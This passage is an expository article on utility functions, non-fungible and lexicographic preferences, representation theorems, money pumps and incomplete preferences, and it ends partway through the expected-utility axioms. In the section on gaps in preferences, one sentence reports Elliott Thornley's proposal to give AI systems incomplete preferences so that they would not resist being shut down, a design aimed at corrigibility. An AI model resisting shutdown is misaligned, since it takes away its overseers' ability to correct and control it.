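# Utility functions over outcomes and non-fungible preferences

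## The paperclips-and-staples example and the terms it needs

A utility function assigns a real number to each possible outcome, giving one outcome a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. Economists use such functions to describe consumers, and philosophers and computer scientists use them to describe rational choice in general. The number need not measure pleasure or money, and it can depend in any way on what the outcome contains. People new to the idea often assume that the number must come from adding up separate goods at fixed rates. Agents whose preferences do work that way treat goods as fungible, meaning that a unit of one good can always replace some fixed amount of another. An agent with non-fungible preferences may want a tenth staple less than the first, or may want staples only if it also has paperclips.

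A 2011 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, shows a conflict between the general definition and the special case. On 19 June, a member writing as XiXiDu posted *Utility Maximization and Complex Values*, a short request for help that drew 38 comments.

### The worry

XiXiDu started from expected utility, the standard rule for choosing when an agent is unsure what its actions will lead to. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

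$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given that the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. The agent works this out for every act open to it and takes the act with the highest result.

XiXiDu was troubled that one unit of utility is as good as any other. Suppose an agent cares about many things, and one of them is far easier to satisfy than the rest. The agent then seems to gain the most utility by spending all its effort on that value and none on the others. XiXiDu considered reassigning utility so that the neglected values count for more, or discounting the value that would otherwise dominate, but thought that either would make the agent inconsistent. On this view, an agent with many values ends up replacing them with a single goal, or at best bases its decisions on the few that are easiest to realize.

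Later in the thread, XiXiDu explained that the worry began with wireheading, which means stimulating the brain directly to produce pleasure instead of getting pleasure from anything one does. If utility has to be a quantity of something physical, such as pleasant bodily sensations, then it seems one should wirehead to maximize it. If utility is instead the number of people one saves, saving people crowds out everything else. And if utility is not a quantity of anything, XiXiDu could not see how a hunter-gatherer who hears about opera for the first time would decide how much utility to give it. XiXiDu rejected wireheading and wanted to know what grounds an expected-utility maximizer could have for rejecting it too.

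One commenter put the worry into arithmetic. Suppose an agent values pleasure, kittens and mathematical knowledge, and its utility is

$$100 \times \text{pleasure} + 50 \times \text{kittens} + 25 \times \text{math}.$$

A kitten costs 1 dollar, a unit of pleasure 10 and a unit of mathematics 20. A dollar then buys 50 points of utility in kittens, 10 in pleasure and 1.25 in mathematics. If the agent moves 20 dollars from kittens to mathematics, it loses 1,000 points and gains 25. The millionth kitten still adds 50 points, so the agent buys kittens forever. XiXiDu was therefore right about this function but, according to the commenter, wrong to think that every utility function has to look like it.

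The same commenter offered the product $\text{pleasure}^3 \times \text{kittens}^2 \times \text{math}$ as an alternative. An agent with 100 kittens and 2 units of mathematics raises this by about 2% with one more kitten and by 50% with one more unit of mathematics, so it won't keep choosing kittens forever just because they are easier to get. Someone else objected that this repeated the error, because there is no more reason for human utility to be a product than a sum, or to have any neat formula at all. The reply was a concession that a product is only one way to get this effect. Up to a rescaling of the values, a product is the only formula for which the total grows in proportion to each value when the others stay fixed. The commenter who pointed this out doubted that human preferences are generally like that.

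### The reply and its three claims

One comment uses paperclips and staples to describe a utility function without a formula. In its example, you are unhappy with lots of paperclips and no staples, equally unhappy with lots of staples and no paperclips, and very happy with lots of both. The commenter assigns a utility of 0 to each of the first two outcomes and 1 to the third. A paperclip doesn't need a utility of its own, because the function takes whole outcomes as inputs, and a paperclip by itself isn't one. In a later exchange about daydreams and films, a commenter argued similarly that a film can be the best part of a day even if a whole day of films wouldn't be best. That commenter added that utility functions need no formula, since "Some are just pairs of numbers."

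From the paperclips the comment went on to a remark about fungible utility in general. Taken together, it makes three claims.

1. Any preferences over outcomes fit some utility function.
2. Fungible utility functions, in which "one unit of X has the same value" whatever else the agent has, are a tiny fraction of all possible utility functions.
3. So if you do not think that your own utility function is fungible, it probably isn't.

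The commenter stated claims 2 and 3 in roughly these words. Claim 1 is only implicit in the phrase "fully general definition" and in how easily the example works, but others in the thread clearly believed it. One of them offered the rule of thumb that rational agents can care about whatever they want, because there are so many ways to order possible worlds.

Each claim needs its own test. Claim 1 is mathematical, and whether it is true depends on what counts as a preference, because some definite rankings cannot be reproduced by any assignment of real numbers. Claim 2 has no clear meaning without a way to measure a fraction of an infinite collection of functions. Claim 3 infers a probability about a person from a count of functions, and another commenter immediately objected that human utility functions might all lie in the tiny region. The claims also use terms, especially "outcome", that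 nobody in the thread defined.

### Outcomes, bundles and preference orderings

An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. "Lots of paperclips" is not an outcome for the agent in the example, because it leaves open whether there are any staples, and how the agent feels about the paperclips depends on that. If the agent cares only about stationery, "lots of paperclips and no staples" is an outcome.

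For real people, the description of an outcome has to be much longer. In *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recalls a point that the game theorist Robert Aumann made to Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. How much a man values receiving 100 dollars can depend greatly on whether his wife survives a dangerous operation. Receiving 100 dollars is therefore not an outcome by itself, and neither is any other brief event. Schwarz concludes that people value entire histories, which may include the distant past and future and the well-being of others.

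A *bundle* is an outcome described by the amount of each good in it. For example, $(4, 1)$ is 4 paperclips and 1 staple. If "lots" means 100, the comment's three outcomes are the bundles $(100, 0)$, $(0, 100)$ and $(100, 100)$.

An agent compares outcomes two at a time. The lecture notes *Utility Theory*, from the University of British Columbia, give the usual notation: $A \succeq B$ means that the agent weakly prefers $A$ to $B$, or in plainer words finds $A$ at least as good. If $A \succeq B$ holds and $B \succeq A$ does not, the agent strictly prefers $A$, written $A \succ B$. If both hold the agent is indifferent, written $A \sim B$. A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes, ties allowed, that meets two conditions:

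- It is *complete*: for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- It is *transitive*: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.

Indifference is easy to confuse with having no view. The agent in the comment is equally unhappy with $(100, 0)$ and $(0, 100)$, so it is indifferent between them, and its ranking can still be complete. An agent that could not compare the two would have a gap in its ranking, which completeness rules out.

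A *utility function* for a preference ordering is a rule $u$ that gives each outcome a real number, with $u(A) \geq u(B)$ exactly when $A \succeq B$.

### What the numbers carry

Suppose an agent most prefers having both paperclips and staples, then staples alone, then paperclips alone, then neither. Here are two utility functions for this agent.

| Bundle (paperclips, staples) | $u$ | $v$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
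| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(100, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(0, 100)$ | 2 | 10 |
| $(100, 100)$ | 3 | 500 |

In all six pairs of the four bundles, the bundle with the higher $u$ also has the higher $v$, so the two columns give the same ranking. An agent that picks the highest $u$ will therefore choose the same bundle as an agent that picks the highest $v$, whichever of the four are on offer. Utility is called *ordinal utility* when only the order of its numbers matters, and any increasing rescaling of an ordinal utility function gives the same ranking.

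The sizes of ordinal numbers can't settle whether two goods are worth more together than separately. In the $u$ column, the values of the two heaps seem to add up, since 1 and 2 make 3. In the $v$ column, their separate values total 11 but the two together are worth 500, which looks like a strong preference for having both. Since both columns describe the same agent making the same choices, we can't infer anything about the agent from either pattern.

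XiXiDu's premise about units of utility runs into the same difficulty. Ordinal utility has no fixed unit, because stretching the scale changes the size of every gap without changing the preferences. A commenter made much the same point, saying that the aim is never to collect utility points and that utilities only track how far an agent gets what it values. This doesn't fully resolve the worry, because XiXiDu asked about *expected* utility, which multiplies utilities by probabilities, so the sizes of the gaps matter.

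The comment's example is also less decisive than it looks, because it ranks three bundles and omits the fourth, $(0, 0)$. If the agent likes having nothing even less than having a single heap, then utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for either heap and 2 for both fit its ranking, and an agent that simply counts heaps would have the same utilities. (The comment's 0, 0 and 1 also fit, with −1 for having nothing.) If instead a single heap is no better than nothing, then neither good adds anything without the other. If utility were a sum of one part for each good, having both heaps would then be no better than having nothing, but the agent strictly prefers having both, so no such sum can fit. The commenter presumably had this second agent in mind, but the example would have to rank the fourth bundle to distinguish it from the first.

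### Linear and additive utility

The terms "linear", "fungible" and "additive" cover two ideas, though people in the thread used them as if they were one. Utility is *linear* (or fungible) when each unit of a good adds the same amount, regardless of how much the agent already has of that good or anything else, as in the formula that led to endless kittens. Utility is *additive* when it is a sum of one function per good. Each function may flatten out, so the hundredth kitten can add less than the first, but it must add the same amount however much mathematics the agent knows.

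Every linear function is additive, but many additive functions are not linear. One commenter explained that ice cream is worth less to them the more of it they have had recently, which is why they also read books and play games with friends. Their utility is therefore not linear in ice cream, but it may still be additive if the books and games don't change how much the next ice cream is worth. Another commenter upvoted XiXiDu's post because it had made them realise that their own utility function wasn't "additive or even approximately additive". This is a stronger claim than saying that their utility isn't fungible, and the comment's claims 2 and 3 don't cover it because they are about fungible utility.

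## Which preferences over outcomes have a utility function

The first of the thread's three claims was that any preferences over outcomes fit some utility function. This is true of a preference ordering, which is complete and transitive by definition, whenever we can list the outcomes, even if the list is endless. It can fail on a continuum of outcomes. If the preferences contain a cycle or leave two outcomes unranked against each other, the claim fails even for a handful of outcomes.

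### Outcomes that fit in a list

When there are finitely many outcomes, we can define a utility function by letting $u(x)$ be the number of outcomes that the agent ranks strictly below $x$. For the agent who finds a heap of paperclips alone, or a heap of staples alone, no better than nothing, $(100, 100)$ gets 3 because the other three bundles rank below it, and those three get 0 because nothing ranks below them.

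The same method works for any preference ordering on finitely many outcomes. Suppose $x \succeq y$. By transitivity, anything strictly below $y$ is also strictly below $x$, so $u(x) \geq u(y)$. If the preference is strict, then $y$ is below $x$ but not below itself, so $u(x)$ exceeds $u(y)$ by at least 1. By completeness, every pair is either a tie or a strict preference, so $u$ matches the whole ranking.

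Counting breaks down when an outcome has infinitely many others below it. Suppose an agent likes each extra paperclip but would rather have a stapler than any number of paperclips. Infinitely many outcomes (no paperclips, one paperclip, two, and so on) then rank below the stapler, and the count is not a number. The repair is to write the outcomes as a list $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$, give the $n$th one a weight of $1/2^n$, and add up weights instead of counting:

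$$u(x) = \sum_{n \,:\, x \succ x_n} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

The weights add up to 1, so the sum is always finite. The proof is almost the same as before. If $x \succeq y$, every weight in the sum for $y$ also appears in the sum for $x$. If $x \succ y$ and $y$ is the $m$th outcome in the list, the sum for $x$ also contains $1/2^m$, which the sum for $y$ lacks. With the stapler first in the list and the paperclip outcomes after it in order, the utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 paperclips are 0, 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16. As the number of paperclips grows, the utility approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, while the stapler has a utility of exactly 1/2. Listing the outcomes in a different order would change the utilities but not the ranking.

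Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the result another way, following the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff. He assigns numbers to the outcomes one at a time. The first gets 0, and any outcome that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Otherwise, the $m$th outcome gets $m$ if it is better than all the earlier ones, $-m$ if it is worse than all of them, and a fraction between the numbers of the earlier outcomes ranked just above and just below it if it falls between them. Such a fraction always exists because there is one between any two different numbers. Fishburn's version also covers some cases where there are too many outcomes to list, because only the *levels* of preference have to fit in a list. For example, an agent that cares only how many whole paperclips it could bend from a length of wire has a utility function, even though the possible lengths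 form a continuum.

### A strict priority on a continuum

Now take an agent that prefers whichever bundle has more paperclips and compares staples only to break a tie. Economists call such preferences *lexicographic*, because a dictionary orders words this way, by the first letter and then by the second. The ranking is complete and transitive, so it is a preference ordering.

As long as both goods come in whole units, it is easy to write down a utility function for this agent:

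$$u(p, s) = p + \frac{s}{s+1}$$

The fraction stays below 1 however many staples there are, so no number of staples makes up for one paperclip. The task gets harder if the agent can have any fraction of a paperclip, and Fishburn leaves a case of this kind to his readers as an exercise. One solution is to list the fractions as $q_1, q_2, q_3, \dots$ and give each its own stretch of the number line, with a width of $1/2^k$ for $q_k$. All the staple amounts then fit inside that stretch:

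$$u(q_k, s) = \sum_{n \,:\, q_n < q_k} \frac{1}{2^n} + \frac{1}{2^k} \cdot \frac{s}{s+1}$$

Every amount of the first good takes up an interval of the line. Now suppose that the agent measures its paperclips by length of wire, and that the length can be any real number of metres from 0 to 1. No list contains all these lengths, so we can no longer give the $k$-th one an interval of width $1/2^k$, and no other arrangement works either. Gorno and Monteiro (2026) give a short proof in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*.

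Suppose that some function $u$ did fit. For each length $p$, the agent strictly prefers $(p, 1)$ to $(p, 0)$, so $u(p, 0) < u(p, 1)$ and there is a non-empty open interval $I_p$ between these two numbers. For any greater length $p'$, the agent prefers $(p', 0)$, which has more wire, to $(p, 1)$, so $u(p, 1) < u(p', 0)$. All of $I_p$ therefore lies to the left of all of $I_{p'}$, and no two of the intervals overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers, so we can pick a different rational for each length. We can write the rationals in a list, so we could list the lengths too. But the lengths are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, which no list can contain, so no such $u$ exists.

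The proof compares only two amounts of staples, 0 and 1, so it applies even when staples do not come in continuous amounts. *New characterizations of completely useful topologies in mathematical utility theory* (Bosi, Daris and Sbaiz, 2024) uses this simpler example, with a continuum for the first good and two levels for the second. A preference over a single good can also lack a utility function. Fishburn describes a ranking of the numbers from −1 to 1 in which a number further from zero is better and, of two numbers equally far away, the positive one is better. Each distance from zero then needs its own interval, as each length of wire did.

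The proof doesn't assume that $u$ is continuous, so it also rules out functions with jumps. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) has a weaker result, that the lexicographic ranking of the plane has no continuous utility function, and states that "every representing function must exhibit a jump discontinuity along vertical lines". That wording wrongly suggests that a function with jumps could represent the ranking. The functions Aryal allows only have to avoid giving a worse bundle a *higher* number. A function that equals the length of the wire, whatever the number of staples, meets this requirement, but it gives $(p, 0)$ and $(p, 1)$ the same number although the agent strictly prefers $(p, 1)$.

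### The exact condition

A preference ordering has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set $Z$ of outcomes (one that we can write in a list) such that whenever $x \succ y$, some $z$ in $Z$ satisfies $x \succeq z \succeq y$. Such a set is *order-dense*. Versions of the theorem go back to Birkhoff and to the economist Gerard Debreu. Hack (2024), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, calls the condition Debreu separability and explains why $z$ may tie with $x$ or $y$. Requiring $z$ to lie strictly between them would exclude an agent that just prefers more paperclips, because no whole number of paperclips lies strictly between 3 and 4.

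The outcomes in $Z$ act as landmarks, and it is easy to build a utility function from them. List them as $z_1, z_2, z_3, \dots$ and let

$$u(x) = \sum_{n \,:\, x \succ z_n} \frac{1}{2^n} + \sum_{n \,:\, x \succeq z_n} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

Neither sum can shrink when $x$ is replaced with something better. Now suppose $x \succ y$, and take a landmark $z$ between them. If $z$ is strictly better than $y$, it counts towards the second sum for $x$ but not for $y$. If $z$ ties with $y$, it counts towards the first sum for $x$ but not for $y$. In both cases, $u(x) > u(y)$.

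Conversely, suppose a utility function exists. To construct the landmarks, we consider the countably many intervals with rational endpoints and choose one outcome whose utility lies in each interval, where there is one. For every pair $x \succ y$ with a third outcome strictly between them, at least one of the chosen outcomes also lies between them. For each remaining pair, no outcome has a utility in the gap between $y$'s utility and $x$'s. These gaps don't overlap, so each contains a different rational number and there are only countably many. We can therefore add one outcome whose utility is an endpoint of each gap.

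Fishburn remarks that order-density has no simple, intuitive interpretation. It can be read as a limit on how many distinctions a ranking makes, since a countable set of landmarks must separate every pair of outcomes where the agent prefers one to the other. The lexicographic agent's ranking exceeds this limit. A landmark between $(p, 0)$ and $(p, 1)$ must itself have length $p$, so every length needs its own landmark, and there are uncountably many lengths.

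Bosi and colleagues discuss another kind of ranking without a utility function, the *Aronszajn chain*. This is an uncountable ranking in which no uncountable part has a utility function. Some Aronszajn chains contain only countably many pairs of neighbours with nothing ranked between them, whereas the ranking of wire with an optional staple has one such pair for every length.

### Continuous preferences

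Checking a ranking for order-density can be awkward, and in 1954 Debreu published a more convenient test. Call a preference ordering *continuous* if sufficiently small changes never upset a strict preference: when $x \succ y$, every bundle close enough to $x$ is still better than every bundle close enough to $y$. Debreu's theorem is that every continuous preference ordering on bundles of finitely many goods has a utility function, and that the function can itself be continuous. (The theorem also covers more abstract spaces, provided that a countable stock of open sets generates all the others.)

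The lexicographic agent fails this test. It prefers $(1/n, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ for every $n$, since any wire is better than none. But as $n$ grows, $(1/n, 0)$ approaches $(0, 0)$, which the agent ranks below $(0, 1)$.

Continuity helps because it guarantees a countable order-dense set of bundles. Suppose an agent can have any non-negative amounts of two goods and prefers bundle $x$ to bundle $y$. The line segment from $x$ to $y$ must contain a bundle ranked strictly between them, because a continuous ranking cannot skip from $x$'s level to $y$'s. By continuity, all bundles close enough to that one also rank strictly between $x$ and $y$, and some of them have rational amounts of both goods. The bundles with rational amounts are therefore order-dense, and there are countably many of them.

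This gives a utility function, but it may not be continuous. For example, if an agent only wants more wire, $u$ could equal the length in metres for lengths below 1 and the length plus 1 for all other lengths. This $u$ orders the lengths correctly but skips the values from 1 up to 2. Here, subtracting 1 from the upper part removes the jump. A function built from weighted landmarks can have infinitely many jumps, and one has to show that a single rescaling removes them all. Debreu's 1954 proof contained an error at this step, but the theorem was true, and he published a correct proof in 1964.

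An agent can have a utility function without having continuous preferences. Suppose it wants at least one metre of wire above all else, does not care about any other difference in length, and otherwise wants more staples. If it has $s$ staples, then $s/(s+1)$, plus 1 if it has at least a metre of wire, is a utility function. Wire has absolute priority here, as in the lexicographic case, but a utility function still exists because only two levels of wire matter.

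### Other number systems and finite precision

The lexicographic agent can rank any two bundles, and it lacks a utility function only because the real numbers can't represent its ranking. One substitute is to let the utility of a bundle be the pair $(p, s)$ and to compare pairs by $p$ first and then by $s$. Another is to use a non-Archimedean number system, which contains a positive number $\varepsilon$ smaller than $1/n$ for every positive whole number $n$. The expression $p + \varepsilon s$ then gives the right order, because $\varepsilon$ times any ordinary amount of staples is smaller than any positive real length of wire. A third good that breaks ties in the first two would be multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$. Neither substitute is a utility function in the ordinary sense, so claim 1 covers this agent only if the definition is changed.

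A real agent would probably never run into the problem. Suppose the agent can measure wire only to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, up to one metre, and never has more than 1,000 staples. There are then 10,001 lengths and about 10 million bundles. If $k$ is the length in tenths of a millimetre, $1001k + s$ is a utility function. More generally, an agent that describes each outcome with a finite string of symbols from an alphabet has only countably many outcomes to rank, because all such strings can be listed. Claim 1 then holds for all its preference orderings, however absolute their priorities.

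Infinite histories are an exception. Fishburn notes that no list can contain every infinite sequence of zeros and ones, so a world that goes on forever has uncountably many possible histories even if each day is only good or bad. A ranking of these histories may still have a utility function, but one is no longer guaranteed.

This solution also requires the agent to round each length to a fixed grid, and limited precision often works differently. An agent that wants longer wire but cannot see a difference of less than 2 millimetres is indifferent between 100 and 101 millimetres and between 101 and 102, yet it prefers 102 to 100. Its indifference is not transitive, so no utility function represents its preferences. Fishburn discusses a similar case in which someone who drinks coffee black cannot taste one grain of sugar but would certainly notice a thousand. Rankings of this kind are called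 *semiorders*. With finitely many outcomes, they have a looser numerical representation in which the agent prefers $y$ to $x$ exactly when $u(y)$ exceeds $u(x)$ by more than 1. For the three lengths above, $u$ can be the length in units of 1.5 millimetres.

### Cycles and the money pump

Things get worse if this short-sighted agent breaks apparent ties by counting staples. Suppose it is choosing among the following bundles.

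| Bundle | Wire | Staples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 mm | 3 |
| B | 101 mm | 2 |
| C | 102 mm | 1 |

The wires in A and B look the same to it, so it prefers A, which has more staples. For the same reason, it prefers B to C. But it can see that C has more wire than A, and it ranks wire above staples, so it prefers C to A. A utility function would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible. Using vectors or infinitesimals as utilities doesn't avoid this, since nothing in an ordered system is greater than itself.

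The standard argument that something is wrong with such preferences is the *money pump*. Suppose the agent holds A and will pay a cent to swap a bundle for one it prefers. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. The trader then offers B for C and a cent, and then A for B and a cent, and the agent accepts both offers. The agent now has A again and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

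This assumes that the agent judges each offer by itself. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the dealing. It can predict that if it ever holds B it will go on to take A, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A and three cents down. It would rather keep C at a cost of one cent, so it refuses the second offer and avoids this pump. (Philosophers have designed other pumps for agents that look ahead, but these rest on further assumptions about how an agent predicts its own choices.) Yet whatever policy the agent follows, it will strictly prefer one of the other options to the one it ends up with, even if it can choose freely among all three.

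### Missing comparisons

A ranking can also lack a utility function because some comparisons are missing. John Wentworth and David Lorell give an example in *Why Not Subagents?*, a LessWrong post about whether a group that acts together must behave like a single utility maximizer. In the example, John and David have to share a pizza. Both think cheese is the worst topping and sausage the best, but they disagree about the three in between. Numbering each person's ranking from 0 upwards gives the following.

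| Topping | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Either member of the pair can veto a swap, so they will swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If we treated "no preference" as a tie, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utilities, even though the pair prefers pepperoni.

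One person's preferences can have gaps like this too. In an example from Fishburn, someone thinks that 1,000 dollars is about the right sum to give a project and likes other sums less the further they are from it. This person prefers 955 dollars to 950, but has no sure preference between either sum and 1,080 dollars.

Preferences without a utility function may still have a weaker *one-way representation*, which economists call a Richter–Peleg representation. It gives equal numbers to outcomes that tie and a higher number to any outcome that the agent strictly prefers, but a higher number need not mean a preference. For the pizzas, one such representation assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to mushroom, 2 to pepperoni, 3 to anchovy and 4 to sausage. Other numbers also work if they put anchovy between cheese and sausage and keep the other four in the same order. Choosing the available option with the highest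 number guarantees one that the pair does not rank below any other available option. But the numbers don't show that anchovy and pepperoni are incomparable.

Robert Aumann studied numbers of this kind in 1962 for preferences over lotteries, and Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg extended the idea to other settings. Fishburn shows that a one-way representation exists for any transitive ranking of a countable set of outcomes, even if the ranking leaves some pairs uncompared. The method is to fill in the missing comparisons consistently and then number the completed ranking as before.

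Gorno and Monteiro find the exact condition for a utility function to exist on any set of outcomes, without assuming that the ranking is complete or even transitive. First, no chain $x_1 \succeq x_2 \succeq \dots \succeq x_1$ may contain a strict preference. Second, once we add every comparison that follows from the given ones by chaining, the ranking must be *separable*. Separability is order-density with sets in place of single landmarks. Roughly, it requires a countable family of non-overlapping sets, none containing one outcome that is strictly better than another. Whenever $x \succ y$, one of these sets must have a member that $x$ is at least as good as, and no member that $y$ is strictly better than. Such a family may exist only after we add imaginary outcomes to the ranking. If the ranking is complete, the whole condition reduces to order-density. If the outcomes fit in a list, the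 condition on chains is enough.

The second part can fail for rankings that people care about. Suppose we rank futures that each contain an endless series of generations. We prefer one future to another if some generation is better off in it and none is worse off, and we count two futures as equally good if they differ only by swapping the fortunes of finitely many generations. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function satisfies both principles. Gorno and Monteiro point out that the ranking is therefore not separable, so it lacks even a one-way representation. The result holds even if each generation is simply well off or badly off, so rounding welfare levels doesn't help.

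We can keep the information that a one-way representation loses by using several functions at once. In a *multi-utility representation*, $x \succeq y$ exactly when every function in a set gives $x$ at least as high a number as $y$. For the pizzas, the John and David columns of the table are such a set, and there is a gap between two toppings when the columns rank them in opposite orders.

Such a set exists for every transitive ranking in which each outcome is as good as itself. For each outcome $w$, let $u_w(x)$ be 1 if $x \succeq w$ and 0 otherwise. If $x \succeq y$, then $x$ is at least as good as everything that $y$ is at least as good as, so no function gives $y$ the higher number. Conversely, if no function gives $y$ the higher number, then $u_y(x) \geq u_y(y) = 1$, so $x \succeq y$. The lexicographic ranking of wire and staples therefore has such a set, but the set must be uncountable.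 If it were countable, we could squeeze each function into the range from 0 to 1, add them up with weights of $1/2^n$, and get a single utility function for the ranking, which we know does not exist. Hack uses the smallest number of functions such a set can have as a measure of the ranking's complexity.

### Does a gap lead to losses?

There is a money-pump argument that rational agents cannot have gaps in their rankings. If it succeeds, the pizza example matters less to claim 1. Suppose that John and David hold a pepperoni pizza and are willing to swap whenever they have no preference against it. They may swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, and end up with a pizza they both like less than the pepperoni. The veto prevents this, but it causes a different loss. Suppose they hold mushroom, and a trader will offer anchovy for it and then pepperoni for the anchovy. John vetoes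 the first swap, so they keep the mushroom when they could have had pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that John and David should therefore sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair's ranking is then complete, with sausage on top, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

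A simple contract like this can be unfair to one side, so the post adds a random element. Suppose the pair starts with anchovy three times in four and with mushroom once in four, and then gets one offer, which is pepperoni if they hold anchovy and anchovy if they hold mushroom. If both men give up their vetoes, their chance of ending up with anchovy falls from 3/4 to 1/4, and David may well refuse to sign. If David instead gives up his veto with a probability of only 1/3, the chance of anchovy stays at 3/4. The contract then only turns a 1/4 chance of mushroom into a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, a change both men want. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a contract like this is available whenever one outcome is better than another and a third is comparable with neither. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, and that agents will tend to complete them.

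The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagreed in a comment on the post. He had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down, which prompted Wentworth to write up the argument. Thornley thinks the loss comes from the veto, not from the gap in preferences. He suggests that an agent with several utility functions follow the Caprice Rule, under which it never makes a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good on all the functions and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining series. An agent that follows this rule will not go from pepperoni to mushroom by way of anchovy, and it will accept anchovy if it can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni. It avoids both losses and still has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

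The rule requires the agent to look ahead, but Thornley thinks this doesn't help his opponents. If the agent can foresee the later trade, it avoids the loss. Otherwise, it never learns that it missed anything, so it has no reason to revise its preferences. He compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The contract argument then applies only when someone far-sighted is choosing the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Even then, completing the preferences may be useless. If the agent is equally likely to meet a trader who would reward it for taking one option or the other, it misses the reward half the time whichever option it is set to choose. Another commenter raised a similar doubt about cycles, asking whether a short-sighted agent that keeps paying to trade in a circle would care, since it gets what it prefers at every step.

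Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know in advance which trades they will be offered, and that examples with two or three choices hide this. Thornley answered that an uncertain agent can apply his rule to the gambles it faces rather than to certain outcomes. A third participant objected that refusing the anchovy is still a mistake, because accepting it and then taking pepperoni if offered never gives a worse result than mushroom and sometimes gives a better one. Thornley replied that the general principle behind this objection would itself produce cyclic preferences among gambles.

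He conceded that each arbitrary choice restricts what the agent may do later, so over time its behaviour may come to look like that of an agent with complete preferences, and that nothing in its present preferences gives it a reason to prevent this. How soon this would happen, if it happens at all, depends on how many different options the agent meets.

The case against incomplete preferences is therefore weaker than the case against cyclic ones. On any finite menu, an agent with a transitive but incomplete ranking has at least one option that it does not rank below another, and it can take that option without regret. The agent with cyclic preferences over A, B and C has no such option among the three. To show that claim 1 holds for every rational agent, its defenders need an argument for completeness that works even against agents that follow the Caprice Rule.

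### Non-fungible goods need not be incomparable

People often say they "can't compare" two things when they mean they would not trade one for the other at a fixed rate. The agent with paperclips and staples ranks all four bundles, even though its goods are not fungible.

Suppose the agent wants paperclips and staples in matched pairs, so its utility is the smaller of the two amounts. It is indifferent between $(4, 1)$ and $(1, 7)$ because each bundle contains one pair. We can check that this is a real tie by improving one bundle slightly. Adding a staple to $(4, 1)$ gives $(4, 2)$, which contains two pairs, and the agent strictly prefers this to $(1, 7)$. John and David fail the same check. They have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, and when we improve the mushroom pizza to pepperoni, they still have no preference between it and anchovy.

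XiXiDu gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who hears about opera for the first time. Such a person may have no view on how an evening of opera compares with a successful hunt, and no utility function can describe a ranking with that gap. The gap doesn't depend on whether opera and hunting are fungible. Someone who knows both well might never accept any amount of one in place of the other and still be able to rank every possible life that contains them. If those lives can be put in a list and the ranking is transitive, a utility function exists.

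## Lotteries: when expected utility describes preferences

An agent can use a ranking of bundles to choose between two bundles, but the ranking may not be enough to choose between two risks. The agent described earlier most prefers having both heaps, then staples alone, then paperclips alone, then nothing. The utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 500, 10, 1 and 0. Suppose the agent can have either 100 staples for certain or a coin flip that gives it both heaps or nothing. With the first set of utilities, the coin flip averages 1.5 and the staples have 2, so the staples rank higher. With the second set, the coin flip averages 250 and the staples have 10, so the coin flip ranks higher. To know which set to average, we also need to know how the agent ranks *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

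Even a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries may not fit any set of numbers. Suppose an agent is so cautious that it judges each lottery by the worst outcome that has any chance of happening. It strictly prefers both heaps to nothing, but it is indifferent between nothing and the coin flip. A utility function whose expected value matched this ranking would need

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(\text{both}) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(\text{nothing}) = u(\text{nothing}),$$

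which makes $u(\text{both})$ equal to $u(\text{nothing})$ and contradicts the strict preference. We can still give each lottery a number that reflects this agent's ranking, namely the utility of its worst outcome. But we can't get such a number by averaging utilities.

### The axioms and the theorem

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published conditions under which expected utility describes preferences. Fishburn's 1968 survey article *Utility Theory* gives a version with three axioms. Let $L$, $M$ and $N$ be lotteries, and let $pL + (1-p)N$ be the lottery that gives $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise.

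- *Ordering*: the agent's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers $L$ to $M$, it also prefers a chance of $L$ to an equal chance of $M$, provided that the alternative is the same. In symbols, if $L \succ M$ and $0 < p < 1$, then $pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N$.
- *Continuity*: if $L \succ M \succ N$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, both strictly between 0 and 1, with $pL + (1-p)N \succ M \succ qL + (1-q)N$.

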